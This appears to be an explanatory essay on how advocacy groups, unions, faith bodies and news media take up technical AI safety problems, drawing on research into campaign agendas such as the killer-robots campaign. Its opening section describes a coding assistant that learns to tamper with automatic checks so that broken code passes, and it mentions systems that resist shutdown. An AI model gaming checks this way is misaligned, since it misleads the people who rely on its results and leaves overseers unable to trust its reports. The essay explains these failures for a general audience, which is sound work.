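# How civil society and the public engage with technical AI safety problems

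## Technical safety problems and the groups that campaign on AI

Technical AI safety is research and engineering that aims to make AI systems behave as their makers intend, and to detect when they do not. The people who do it work in AI companies, universities, government institutes and a handful of research charities. Much of it concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. Civil society consists of organised groups outside government and business, such as charities, campaign groups, unions, faith bodies, professional associations and volunteer movements. These groups mostly hear about technical safety work second-hand.

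A few of the problems on the specialists' list have become public causes, but many others have stayed in technical papers and expert meetings, partly because they are awkward to campaign on. This section covers how technical problems reach the public and what happens when they do not.

### What the specialists study

Alignment is the match between what an AI system does and what its developers and users want from it. Suppose a company wants a programming assistant that writes working software, and trains it with a reward signal each time its code passes a set of automatic checks. Code can also pass by tampering with the checks, and if tampering earns the reward too, training strengthens that habit. The pass rate may then rise while a customer's payroll program still pays people the wrong amount. This is an alignment failure, because the system has become very good at passing the checks without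 reliably producing the working software the company wanted. Specialists worry about the same problem in systems that act for long periods with little supervision and higher stakes.

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, or tends to do, under stated conditions. To test what a model can do, testers might give it two hours and a fixed set of tools on a practice network of 100 computers, then count how many it breaks into. A score of 12 means very little without those conditions, because the same model might break into 40 with more time, better tools or its safety filters switched off. A low score is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the testers may have failed to draw out the model's ability. To test what a model tends to do, testers might leave a password in the files and see how often the model uses it without being told to.

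Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal computation. A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that turn input text into output text through a long series of calculations. Researchers might feed it a thousand true statements and a thousand false ones, record the intermediate results of the calculations, and look for a pattern that is strong for the false statements and weak for the true ones. If they find one, they can artificially strengthen or weaken it and see whether the model's answers change. A change is evidence that the pattern helps cause the answers, which a correlation alone would not show. Even a successful study of this kind explains only one part of the model's behaviour.

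All three are hard to see from outside a laboratory, though for somewhat different reasons. Anyone with a subscription can question a chatbot, but that tests only the finished product, including its filters. More informative evaluations need versions from before release, versions without safeguards, or logs of the steps the system took, and the developer decides who gets those. Interpretability research requires a model's weights. Outsiders can study models whose developers publish the weights, but they have to guess how far the findings apply to other models. Alignment failures are the hardest to see because they can look like success from outside, as the programming assistant did on the company's charts. If a failure occurs once in ten thousand conversations, the user who encounters it sees one strange answer and can't tell whether it is a fluke or a tendency. The public usually learns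 of a problem only if the developer discloses it or someone gets hurt.

### Who campaigns on AI, and for what

Only some of the groups that campaign on AI began with technical safety problems. Digital-rights groups came to AI from questions about surveillance, free expression and the power of technology companies. AlgorithmWatch's *Our Approach* describes a method it calls evidence-based advocacy, in which the group first produces scientific studies, investigative journalism and policy analysis, then draws on them for recommendations and campaigns. Its three topics are fundamental rights (automated decisions in workplaces, schools, policing and social benefits), public debate and democracy, and the industry's concentration of power and environmental footprint. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Vision, Mission & Values*, the group also builds its own tools for analyzing automated systems and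 publicly calls out misuse. Like safety researchers, it has technical skill, but it applies that skill to systems already making decisions about people.

That choice has sometimes set it against them. Just after the British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, the group's head of tech research, Oliver Marsh, complained in *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks* that the summit had added to the attention journalists and well-resourced organisations were already giving "frontier" catastrophes. The harms he listed included those to Kenyan workers who labelled toxic text for ChatGPT for $1.32 to $2 an hour. He also compared the €113 million that technology companies had spent lobbying the EU in a year with the roughly €2 million a year that one of the main philanthropic funds for European groups spent on advocacy. Comparing a whole industry with a single fund favours his case,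 but the gap would still be wide after some correction. Marsh thought the companies' agreement to let governments test models before deployment could be useful, and he wanted the tests to cover labour, data collection and environmental effects as well.

Fight for the Future, an American group, works more by mobilisation. Its *The Future is Ours* describes a small team of technologists, creatives and policy experts who take "complex, seemingly obscure, policy issues" and make them "resonate on a visceral level". Bringing a technical problem into public life takes much the same work, although the AI campaigns the group singles out oppose the technology's use in surveillance and warfare. In September 2026, in a week when the heads of leading AI companies stepped up their own warnings, the group issued *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). The statement calls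 for strict regulation of present and future harms, and counts damage by swarms of AI agents among the dangers. It also asks lawmakers not to undermine open source models or entrench the biggest firms. Three years earlier, Marsh had seen talk of frontier risk as a distraction that served the powerful. Fight for the Future shares that suspicion of the powerful but accepts much of the risk as real. Because these are two different organisations, the contrast does not show that digital-rights groups as a whole have changed their position.

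Other groups were founded to address catastrophic risk, especially existential risk, meaning human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. They all want to stop the development of superintelligence, AI that would outperform people at practically everything, but they disagree about how to stop it and for how long.

PauseAI is a network of volunteers and local groups with a small non-profit organisation at the centre. In its *FAQ*, PauseAI asks governments to halt development of the largest general-purpose systems until someone knows how to make them provably safe and until they are under democratic control. The group does not regard today's models as an existential threat, and says almost all existing AI would stay legal. Its methods are protest, lobbying and public information. PauseAI US, a separate American body, says in *Donate to help pause AI* that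 impact comes from public pressure and "not from technical jargon". Yet people who march with PauseAI are also supporting technical demands, whether or not they know it. The treaty proposal in PauseAI (2024) would create an international agency to approve large training runs and new deployments. Approval for deployment would involve evaluations and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm, in order to find and fix its faults), though the proposal adds that evaluations alone are not enough to rely on.

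ControlAI wants to prohibit superintelligent AI, which its *Superintelligent AI* defines as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation". The group informs the public, helps people write to their representatives, and briefs lawmakers. The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, has a wider remit that includes nuclear war and military AI. Its *Our mission* lists policy work, public education, research, grants and the founding of new institutions. In *Our Position on AI* (2024), the institute calls for a pause on frontier AI experiments and a moratorium on superintelligence that would last at least 15 years and end only with strong safety guarantees and a worldwide process of public consent. It also funds technical safety research.

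Child-safety organisations focus on the products children use. Common Sense Media, the most prominent of them in the American debate on chatbots, surveys families, rates products, supplies lessons to schools and lobbies legislators. It now runs what it calls an AI Safety Institute, which focuses on whether AI systems suit children's development. Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* rated social AI companions, chatbots that play the part of a friend or partner, as "Unacceptable" for minors. The organisation wants no one under 18 to use them, and it wants age checks that go beyond asking users how old they are. Such ratings resemble laboratory evaluations but have a big practical advantage, because assessors can test the same product a teenager would use without the developer's help. The cause also easily attracts support across party lines. Axios' *Youth and family groups push chatbot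 restrictions* (2025) lists the consumer group Public Citizen and the conservative Family Policy Alliance as backing the same recommendations.

Unions focus on who decides how AI enters the workplace. The AFL-CIO, an American federation of 63 unions and nearly 15 million workers, runs an education and mobilisation programme for members and has a task force that presses for state and local laws. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out principles for giving workers a say while developers are researching and designing a system, when an employer introduces it, and in collective bargaining. The federation calls its agenda "worker-centered AI safety", which covers production quotas set by algorithms, privacy and job losses. Safety researchers at frontier AI companies may use the term "AI safety" for a largely different set of problems.

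Faith bodies argue from human dignity. Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, a formal teaching letter published on 25 May 2026, to AI. The Vatican's *Magnifica Humanitas* uses human dignity as the criterion for steering technical progress. According to Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026), Leo compares the AI race to the Tower of Babel, and he signed the letter 135 years to the day after Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, the Church's founding text on labour and capital. In the United States, the National Association of Evangelicals' *Athens Summit Moves AI Ethics From Principles to Action* describes a multifaith statement on the general principles of accuracy, transparency, privacy, security and human dignity. Two evangelical leaders addressed the technical problem much more directly in an open letter to President Trump. According to Perrigo's *With Letter to Trump,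 Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*, they opposed "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control", which is a fair lay description of an alignment failure.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST and AI and Faith Launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative* announces curricula that will explain AI safety questions to religious communities. The Future of Life Institute funds the initiative, an example of how the types of group overlap more than classifications of them suggest.

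Some nonprofits do both research and advocacy, which further blurs the line between the two. The clearest example is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that studies the dangers of superintelligence. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) drew on the institute's research to argue for a global treaty modelled on arms control. Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) then published a full draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty would cap the computation anyone may use to train a model, check compliance by tracking specialised chips, and ban research that leads towards superintelligence. Scher and his co-authors think it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they concede that the political will for it does not exist.

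In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes, writing on behalf of PauseAI, suggest how different groups might work together, using four roles from the movement strategist Bill Moyer. Citizens, who include scientists and science communicators, make a concern respectable. Change agents organise those citizens, reformers work inside institutions, and rebels force attention to the issue from the margins. They place PauseAI among the change agents, and ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute among the reformers. They call the scheme a rule of thumb, and the piece also asks for donations. A union federation would not fit neatly into any one role, because it bargains, lobbies and mobilises its members.

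The groups that campaign on AI may not form a single movement. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, from late 2025, found little to connect Hollywood writers striking over AI clauses, neighbours protesting against a data centre, and researchers writing about superintelligence. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, told Transformer that climate campaigners use very different tactics, but that this mix works because they share the goal of slowing and reversing global warming. She was unsure whether groups concerned with AI could ever agree on a comparable goal.

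### Concern, salience and framing

Public worry about AI is easy to confuse with the political will that the treaty is said to lack. Salience is how important people judge an issue to be compared with other issues, which differs from how worried they say they are when a pollster asks about it. For example, a retired bus driver might sincerely tell a telephone interviewer that she is very concerned about AI, because she has read about chatbots and teenagers and her grandson can't find office work. Asked to rank the country's problems, she might still put AI ninth, after prices, hospital waiting lists, housing, crime, immigration, taxes, schools and the state of the roads.

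Both answers are honest. A newspaper could accurately report the first as public alarm, but a candidate who wanted her vote would talk about prices, and so would a sitting member of parliament who went by her letters. Da Rui and Fournes report that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with PauseAI's position at its Brussels conference but asked for more public support. This is a single remark, reported by a group that offers to supply that support. It is still believable that politicians would want public support before acting. The bus driver can say "very concerned" without any effort, but acting on an issue takes a politician time and loses her allies and perhaps investment, and voters who rank the issue ninth are unlikely to reward her for it.

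Framing affects where an issue lands in that ranking. Framing an issue means selecting and stressing some aspects of it so that a particular cause, judgement or remedy seems natural. Suppose an evaluation finds that a chatbot's safeguards weaken over very long conversations. Three groups could report this result accurately and still call for different remedies. A child-safety group would talk about a lonely fifteen-year-old using the chatbot at two in the morning, and call for an age limit. A union would talk about a hospital that installed it over the nurses' objections, and call for the right to bargain over such decisions. A group that wants a pause would say that companies cannot control even the systems they have now, so they should stop building stronger ones.

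Campaigners sometimes use the same words for different dangers, and a reader could easily think they mean the same one. The California union leader Lorena Gonzalez said at the launch of the AFL-CIO initiative that "unregulated AI poses an existential threat to workers, the public and humanity". Evan Greer, who directs Fight for the Future, wrote of an "existential threat to human rights and liberty, if not humanity itself". PauseAI uses "existential" literally, to mean that everybody might die.

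Some findings are much easier to use in a campaign than others. The case of the chatbot that becomes more permissive after midnight already involves a teenager, a nurse and a company to blame. An interpretability study that has found a pattern associated with false statements in a file of numbers has none of these, so campaigners who want to use it have to add the people themselves.

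## How advocacy groups choose which AI risks to work on

Campaigners have won international bans on several kinds of weapon since the early 1990s, but they have left at least as many comparable weapons alone, as the American political scientist Charli Carpenter pointed out in *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda* (2011). The harm a weapon does therefore can't fully explain whether campaigners take it up. Carpenter has spent years studying why some causes attract campaigns and others don't. Most of the research on this question concerns human rights, disarmament and global health, but it also covers one AI issue in detail, autonomous weapons. The campaign against them began when a roboticist took a worry about his own field to humanitarian groups.

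### What makes an issue attractive

The best-known explanation focuses on the characteristics of the issue. In *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), the political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink argued that two kinds of issue work well for campaigns that cross national borders: bodily harm to vulnerable people, especially when a short causal chain connects the harm to someone responsible, and the denial of legal equality. A guard beating a prisoner is easy to campaign against because the story involves two people and can be told in one sentence. A famine that follows a change in export rules may kill far more people, but campaigners have to explain trade policy before they can accuse anyone.

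AI raises issues of both bodily harm and unequal treatment. A chatbot that encourages a teenager to hurt himself is an example of the first, and a hiring system that marks down women's applications is an example of the second. Existential risk would mean bodily harm to everyone, but it fits the first category less well because nobody has suffered it yet and most of the many steps from a training run to human extinction are disputed.

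Research on global health supports the point about causal chains. Uwe Gneiting of Oxfam and other researchers compared pairs of health problems, such as tobacco and alcohol, that were similar in type and harm but had received different amounts of attention. In *What explains advocacy success in setting global agendas?*, Gneiting (2016) explained that campaigners found it easier to portray the tobacco industry as a villain because smoking leads more directly to disease than drinking does, and no amount of it is healthy. He also warned against treating such qualities as fixed. Advocates can do little about how many people a disease affects, but they can change who gets blamed, as tobacco campaigners did by presenting smoking as a matter of public health rather than personal responsibility. A global tobacco treaty still seemed highly unrealistic a few years before governments adopted one.

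Carpenter, Duygulu and colleagues (2014), in *Explaining the Advocacy Agenda*, asked the people who make these choices. They ran focus groups with practitioners in human security, a field concerned with protecting civilians from threats such as war and indiscriminate weapons, to learn how the powerful organisations at its centre select issues. Participants talked about five sets of factors:

- the attributes of the person or group promoting the issue
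- the attributes of the organisation that might adopt it
- the wider political context
- the attributes of the issue
- relations within the advocacy network

When participants judged specific candidate issues, though, they mostly talked about the issue's attributes and about relations within the network. Carpenter wrote on the political science blog Duck of Minerva that practitioners pay "lip-service" to a range of factors, but that factors within the network are especially important.

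Carpenter and her colleagues think network relations matter so much because they affect how advocates judge everything else. Suppose a children's charity gets a memo from an unknown researcher about chatbots that encourage self-harm. If three allied charities already work on chatbots, the memo looks like useful evidence of a serious problem. If none of them do, the same memo may look like one person's hobby, and the charity's director may wonder whether the problem is within her remit. This finding comes from focus groups, where people may not describe their decisions accurately. But advocates have little reason to exaggerate how closely they watch other organisations, since admitting it is less flattering than saying they follow the evidence. This part of the finding is therefore fairly believable.

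Advocacy groups can also neglect an issue that has the right attributes. Children born of wartime rape seem to meet Keck and Sikkink's conditions, because they are vulnerable and stigmatized, and their situation results from an obvious crime. Yet human rights groups had paid them little attention when Carpenter (2007) ran focus groups on the subject for *Studying Issue (Non)-Adoption in Transnational Advocacy Networks*. She concluded that adoption depends more on what happens across issue networks than within any one of them. For example, if a problem concerns both children's rights and sexual violence in war, the groups working on each could treat it as a second priority.

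### Gatekeepers and killer robots

A gatekeeper organisation is a well-connected advocacy group whose adoption of an issue leads others to adopt it. *Targeting Lethal Weapons* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, 2019) traces the idea to the political scientist Clifford Bob, who found that a few human rights groups held most of the staff, money, political access and credibility in their field. Carpenter similarly identified Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross as the two most powerful gatekeepers in disarmament.

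In 2007 Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at Sheffield with no experience of advocacy, began calling for international rules on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. In 2009 he and three other academics founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. They first approached the powerful disarmament groups, but none took up the issue. Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross both dismissed it as "too science-fiction". As late as spring 2011, no campaign group had formally put autonomous weapons on its agenda.

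In Carpenter's account, two events changed this. In September 2011 the president of the Red Cross, Jakob Kellenberger, made such weapons a respectable concern by discussing their legal implications in a speech. Then in November 2012 Human Rights Watch published a report, *Losing Humanity*, that called for a ban. Carpenter wrote in World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy* that within a month nine well-known organisations had joined the steering committee of a new campaign. Thirty groups came to a conference in London the following April, just before the campaign's public launch, and 29 organisations had officially joined by mid-May.

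Public concern does not explain which risks advocacy groups choose. Carpenter noted that the public had barely heard of autonomous weapons, while remotely piloted drones worried many people but had attracted no comparable campaign for a ban. She concluded, in another post on Duck of Minerva, that people with a new cause have to market it through the hubs of a network, and that their chances depend on social ties. Her book *"Lost" Causes* (2014) compares the campaign against autonomous weapons with causes that fared differently. One is the movement against infant male circumcision, which affects nearly three million boys a year. Parents, health workers and children's rights advocates have long opposed the practice, but the large human rights organisations have shown little interest.

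### The people who move between campaigns

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen interpret the history of the killer-robots campaign differently. They studied six disarmament campaigns, from landmines in 1992 to killer robots in 2013, by mapping links between organisations' websites, interviewing campaigners and following their careers. They found that largely the same organisations and people ran one campaign after another. They call the most important of these people issue-professionals, meaning specialists who take their knowledge and contacts with them when they change employers. For example, Mary Wareham worked on landmines, cluster munitions and small arms for several organisations before she coordinated the killer-robots campaign from Human Rights Watch.

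Campaigners can get round a gatekeeper or an unenthusiastic employer by founding their own organisation. Richard Moyes expressed interest in a ban on autonomous weapons in 2008 but found little support at the charity where he then worked. In 2011 he and Thomas Nash, a colleague from the campaign against cluster bombs, founded Article 36. It publicly called for a ban in March 2012, eight months before Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*. According to Wareham, a planning memo had gone round Human Rights Watch for about a year "with no particular urgency". Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen think the organisation moved when it did because it wanted to define the campaign before somebody else could. They also point out that Kellenberger's speech was hardly a call to action. He said that much would depend on sensors and programming, and asked his audience to consider whether autonomous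 weapons might spare civilians.

The landmine campaign followed a similar course. The Red Cross had been drawing attention to the harm landmines do since the 1950s, but it preferred regulation, such as a requirement that mines disable themselves after a war. It endorsed a ban only in February 1994, more than a year after six other groups had formed the campaign's steering committee.

The same research casts doubt on the idea that campaigns begin when events make an issue urgent. Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch tried to build a campaign on small arms after the Rwandan genocide of 1994, but the network was busy with landmines. A broad campaign began only after governments had signed the landmine treaty. Campaigners on cluster munitions later moved into the campaign against nuclear weapons in much the same way, and brought their methods with them. The nuclear campaign, which had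 used old anti-war slogans, began to collect survivors' testimony and medical evidence instead.

Campaigners' habit of reusing methods affects what they ask for. Sharkey's committee wanted regulation of autonomous weapons, which would have involved long technical arguments about degrees of autonomy and how to program a robot. The campaign demanded a complete ban on humanitarian grounds, as the landmine campaign had. "We don't do arms control," Wareham explained. When specialists bring a technical problem to campaigners, the campaigners may therefore demand something different from what the specialists wanted.

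The familiar demand for a ban had a drawback in this case. Laura Boillot, another veteran of these campaigns, said earlier ones had relied on bringing forward victims, and "we can't do that with killer robots because these weapons haven't been used". By November 2018 only 28 countries had called for a ban. Britain, which had supported the campaign on arms transfers, opposed a ban, and Norway, which had sponsored earlier humanitarian campaigns, had not joined the call.

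The two accounts are easier to reconcile than the researchers suggest. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen studied the six most prominent disarmament campaigns of a 25-year period. Because all six got started, the study is good evidence about who starts campaigns, but it can't show how often a large organisation prevents one. Carpenter's neglected causes are better evidence on that. The order of events in 2012 is also ambiguous. Article 36 called for a ban first, but most of the other groups joined after Human Rights Watch had published its report. Seven organisations, including Article 36 and Human Rights Watch, had agreed to form a coalition only days before publication, so the report may have led other groups to join or may only have publicised a movement that was already under way.

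For an outsider, the difference between the two theories may not matter much. Sharkey understood the technology better than the campaigners did, but he had no campaign for five years, until a group of people who already knew each other took up the issue. A researcher with a worrying result about language models could be in the same position.

### Three AI issues compared

The author made the comparison below by applying this research. None of the scholars above rated these three issues side by side, and other people might fill in some boxes differently.

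| | Harm to minors from chatbots | Autonomous weapons | Lack of reliable interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Victim** | A particular child, with a family who can speak | Civilians in future wars, when the campaign began | Nobody identifiable |
| **Culprit** | The company that runs the chatbot | Armies and arms manufacturers | Unclear; perhaps developers who release models they cannot explain |
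| **Causal chain** | Short, though the company can point to other causes | Short once a weapon fires, but it may not lead to a person who chose the target | Long: tests miss a hidden fault, the developer releases the model, and the fault later does damage |
| **Remedy** | Age limits, safety tests, liability | A treaty that bans the weapons | Research that may not succeed, with limits on use in the meantime |
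| **Fit with existing mandates** | Strong for child-safety, mental health and consumer groups | Strong once campaigners had presented it as a humanitarian issue | Weak outside research institutes and some catastrophic-risk groups |

Harm to minors does well on every row. It is a proximate harm, one that is happening now or that people can picture in their own lives, and bereaved families can sue, as the parents of sixteen-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in 2025. Its weakest point is the causal chain, because a lonely teenager usually has other troubles that a company's lawyers will point to. Chatbots resemble alcohol more than tobacco here, since many people use them without coming to harm. Campaigners can get around this by focusing on children and arguing that no amount is safe for them, as Common Sense Media did when it rated AI companions unacceptable for anyone under 18.

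Autonomous weapons look unpromising on the first row of the table, and a theory based only on the attributes of issues would have predicted no campaign against them. The factor in the last row probably explains why there was one. Disarmament groups already had lawyers who knew the laws of war, diplomats willing to talk to them, and a successful model in the landmine treaty. Once they could describe autonomous weapons as another kind of indiscriminate weapon, they could use the campaign methods they already knew.

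Interpretability is a poor candidate for advocacy by every criterion. The problem is a lack of knowledge about how AI models work, so the harm comes from some other fault that better knowledge might have revealed. Advocacy networks could also each leave the issue to others, as they did with children born of wartime rape. A consumer group may regard it as a matter for scientists, while scientists may regard it as a matter of research funding.

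Campaigners could draw attention to AI systems' unexplained decisions by pointing to someone harmed by one. Suppose a hospital system recommends ten times the correct dose of a drug, the patient dies, and the manufacturer can't say why the system made the error. A patients' group might then demand that no hospital buy a system whose maker can't explain its decisions. That would be a good campaign, but it would not fully meet the needs of researchers, who want to find dangerous faults before anybody gets hurt. A manufacturer might also satisfy the group with a plausible written explanation that has little to do with the model's internal computation.

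### Present harms and catastrophic risk

Some groups that campaign on AI have regarded each other's issues as a distraction. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Other researchers working on AI risks objected that the letter gave too much attention to speculative dangers and ignored harm the industry was already doing.

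*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes two stereotypes, "Ethics" and "Alignment", mainly to argue that real opinions don't divide so neatly. In its account, the Ethics camp accuses the Alignment camp of believing the industry's hype, coming from a narrow and privileged background, and drawing money and officials' attention away from people whom AI is already hurting. The Alignment camp replies that its critics answer serious arguments with ridicule, and that working only on present harms may be futile if a much larger disaster is coming. Some of its members also dispute that they get more than their share of resources.

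Much of this disagreement is about probability. If one campaigner thinks there is a one in ten chance of AI that nobody can control, and another thinks it practically impossible, they will disagree about how urgent the problem is, how much to spend on it and how strict the law should be, even if they share the same values. Bristow and colleagues think that values differ as well. Alignment researchers tend to count everyone's interests, including those of future generations, while AI ethics researchers give priority to people who already bear the heaviest burdens. Both camps nonetheless think that technology companies usually fail to take their responsibilities seriously, and they support many of the same policies.

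The dispute about resources depends on whether support for one cause reduces support for the other. Experiments with the public have found little sign that reading about existential risk makes people care less about present harms, but they can't show whether a foundation that funds one kind of work would otherwise have funded the other.

The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 gives some indication of whether the division is closing. The Future of Life Institute had organised a much narrower statement the previous October, whose signatories asked only for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be developed safely (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). A coalition drafted the declaration at several workshops and met in New Orleans in January to ratify it. The institute's *This is What it Means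 to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) names supporters as far apart as Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster, and Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate. Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded the AI Now Institute to study the social effects of AI, endorsed the declaration alongside Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two computer scientists well known for warning about losing control of AI.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) contains 33 principles, including a prohibition on superintelligence. Others would require an off-switch for powerful systems and forbid designs that can copy themselves or resist shutdown. Most of the rest concern matters closer to daily life, including monopolies, privacy, children's emotional attachment to chatbots, and criminal penalties for executives responsible for certain harms. One principle would require chatbots to be tested before release,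 as drugs are, and the first danger it lists is an increase in suicidal thoughts.

The principles cover technical safety, but mostly without its usual vocabulary, and the terms "alignment" and "interpretability" don't appear. The closest to interpretability is Failure Transparency, the principle that people should be able to find out why a system did harm and who should answer for it, much as a patients' group would want to after someone was given the wrong dose. Another principle is that humans should be able to understand AI systems as well as override them. A company might satisfy Failure Transparency by keeping good records of what a system did, but if "why" refers to the model's internal computation, current methods often can't explain it.

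By 19 September 2026 the website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* listed 42 organisations, including PauseAI, ControlAI, the consumer group Public Citizen, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. A list like this is a real change from 2023, when the Future of Life Institute's letter set people worried about present harms against people worried about future ones. But signatories agree only "with the spirit" of the principles, which commits them to little. A teachers' union that signed because of the child-protection clauses has not promised to lobby for a ban on superintelligence. Fight for the Future, AlgorithmWatch and Common Sense Media are not on the list, which may have various explanations, including that nobody asked them to sign.

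Gneiting's research suggests another reason for caution. He found that successful advocacy networks need both a shared account of the problem and allies from beyond their usual base, and that these aims often conflict. The statement of October 2025 had one clear demand. The declaration has a much wider coalition, but it is hard to say in a sentence what its members want Congress to do first. In a poll of 1,004 likely American voters (Future of Life Institute's *New Poll*, 2026), its most popular principle was that humanity must remain in control of AI, and 83% agreed with it. Campaigners for a pause and campaigners for better labour contracts can both accept that principle while asking for entirely different laws.

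Fight for the Future's September 2026 statement is further evidence that the division has narrowed, because it did not suggest that lawmakers had to choose between present and future harms. Groups still disagree about remedies. Fight for the Future wants rules that leave open source models alone, but the international agency that PauseAI proposes could well restrict which models people can publish. Groups that now agree AI is dangerous could therefore take opposite sides on a bill.

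### Mandates and money

A group can believe a risk is serious and still have nobody to work on it. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen argue that campaigning builds expertise in particular laws, procedures and negotiating bodies, which makes similar issues easier to take on later. A union already employs people who negotiate contracts, so adding a clause about scheduling software takes little extra work. To campaign on interpretability, it would have to hire someone who understood the research and explain to its members why their dues were paying for it.

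A signature can be a poor guide to what an organisation does. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom helped found the steering committee against killer robots, and the network analysis placed it at the centre of the campaign. But when the researchers examined its disarmament website in June 2017, they found 28 mentions of "killer robots" and 228 of "nuclear ban negotiations". Several other organisations on the committee were also only loosely involved, though well-known individuals represented them. A similar count could help gauge how much the 42 signatories of the declaration care about superintelligence.

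Lack of money further limits which risks groups can work on. Wareham told the researchers in 2017 that funding for the robots campaign was "dropping off", and Boillot blamed part of the shortage on three weapons campaigns running at the same time. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that lobbied on catastrophic risk, closed in 2025 when its funding ran out. Groups concerned with present harms are also short of money, as Marsh's complaint about the small sums available to European advocacy groups shows.

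A funder that also runs campaigns can have some of the influence of a gatekeeper. The Future of Life Institute gives grants, convened the meeting in New Orleans, and in early 2026 began an advertising campaign about AI in five American states with a budget of up to $8 million. It can offer a smaller group money and contacts as well as an issue to work on. It probably can't make a union or a church care about a technical problem that means nothing to its members. A group that takes the money may also still prefer its own demands, as the disarmament groups preferred theirs to Sharkey's.

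Groups concerned with large-scale risks can also work on harms to individuals. The institute's stated aim is to steer technology away from extreme, large-scale risks. In March 2026, according to a notice published with Hardin, it began a partnership with Florida's state agencies to train crisis counsellors and collect reports of harm from AI companions.

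## What the news covers, and what incidents change

Advocacy groups can write to their own members, but most people hear about an AI risk only when journalists report it. Coverage also affects how important an issue seems. Researchers call this effect agenda-setting, after *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), by the communication researchers Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw. During the American presidential campaign of 1968, they asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues concerned them most. They also measured how much attention each issue got in the newspapers, magazines and news broadcasts that served the town. The issues ranked in almost the same order by voters' concern as by amount of coverage.

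A match like that doesn't show which ranking came first, because editors may have covered what they knew their audience cared about. Shanto Iyengar and Donald Kinder tested this in the 1980s by editing television news before people watched it. Viewers who saw extra stories about a problem, such as weak national defence, came to rate that problem as more important. The extra coverage raises a problem's salience, but people's opinions about it may stay the same. The retired bus driver who ranked AI ninth might move it up to fifth after a month of front-page stories without changing her mind about AI.

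It is difficult for a problem to stay on front pages for a month. In *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988), the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk argued that every place where people discuss public problems has a limited carrying capacity. A newspaper has only so many pages and reporters, and a legislature has time for only so many hearings. Websites have no page limit, but reporters and readers' patience are still limited. Problems therefore compete for space, and drama and novelty help them win it. Rival framings of the same problem also compete.

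### Which AI risks got into the news

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, examined online news from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa between January 2022 and October 2024. They searched GDELT, a global news database, for 40 AI-related terms and were able to download 31,252 articles. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, picked out the articles that described an effect of AI and summarised each harm in a sentence. It found 36,793 harms in 12,385 articles and sorted them into seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier classifications from universities, governments and industry.

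The table adds up the study's counts for the six countries. An article that described several kinds of harm appears in several rows.

| Kind of risk | Articles | Share of articles reporting a harm |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 4,477 | 36.1% |
| Malicious use | 4,099 | 33.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 2,494 | 20.1% |
| System safety, failures and limitations | 2,366 | 19.1% |
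| Misinformation | 2,359 | 19.0% |
| Privacy and security | 1,850 | 14.9% |
| Human-computer interaction | 1,150 | 9.3% |

System safety, the category closest to technical AI safety, has a 19% share. It includes systems that pursue goals of their own, have dangerous abilities or can't be interpreted, but also systems that just don't work very well, so a story about a chatbot that can't do long division would count. The study doesn't report these separately, so the share for alignment or interpretability is almost certainly lower than 19%, and could be much lower.

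In the academic papers in the MIT repository, malicious use ranks third among the risks and misinformation ranks last, whereas in the news they came second and fifth. Allaham and colleagues conclude that researchers often focus on technical failures, while journalists prefer harms with tangible effects on society. Malicious use appears in 71% of the papers and a third of the articles, but only the rankings are worth comparing, because the papers are meant to list every risk and a news story usually has room for one or two.

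The researchers also found differences between countries. South African outlets wrote most about socioeconomic harm, while British outlets wrote slightly more about malicious use than about socioeconomic harm. But some countries' articles came mostly from one newspaper. The Jerusalem Post supplied 71% of the Israeli articles, and the Daily Maverick supplied 72% of the South African ones. American outlets supplied nearly two thirds of the whole sample.

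The study compared US outlets by political leaning, as rated by the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Right-leaning outlets mentioned malicious use in 43% of their articles, against 36% for left-leaning outlets, and discrimination or toxic content in 36%, against 25%. They wrote less about socioeconomic and environmental harm, at 26% against 37%. Outlets could also make opposite complaints within the same category. On discrimination, right-leaning outlets objected that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founding fathers as people of colour, while left-leaning outlets reported that police had arrested a pregnant woman, Porcha Woodruff, after a face-recognition system wrongly matched her to a carjacker.

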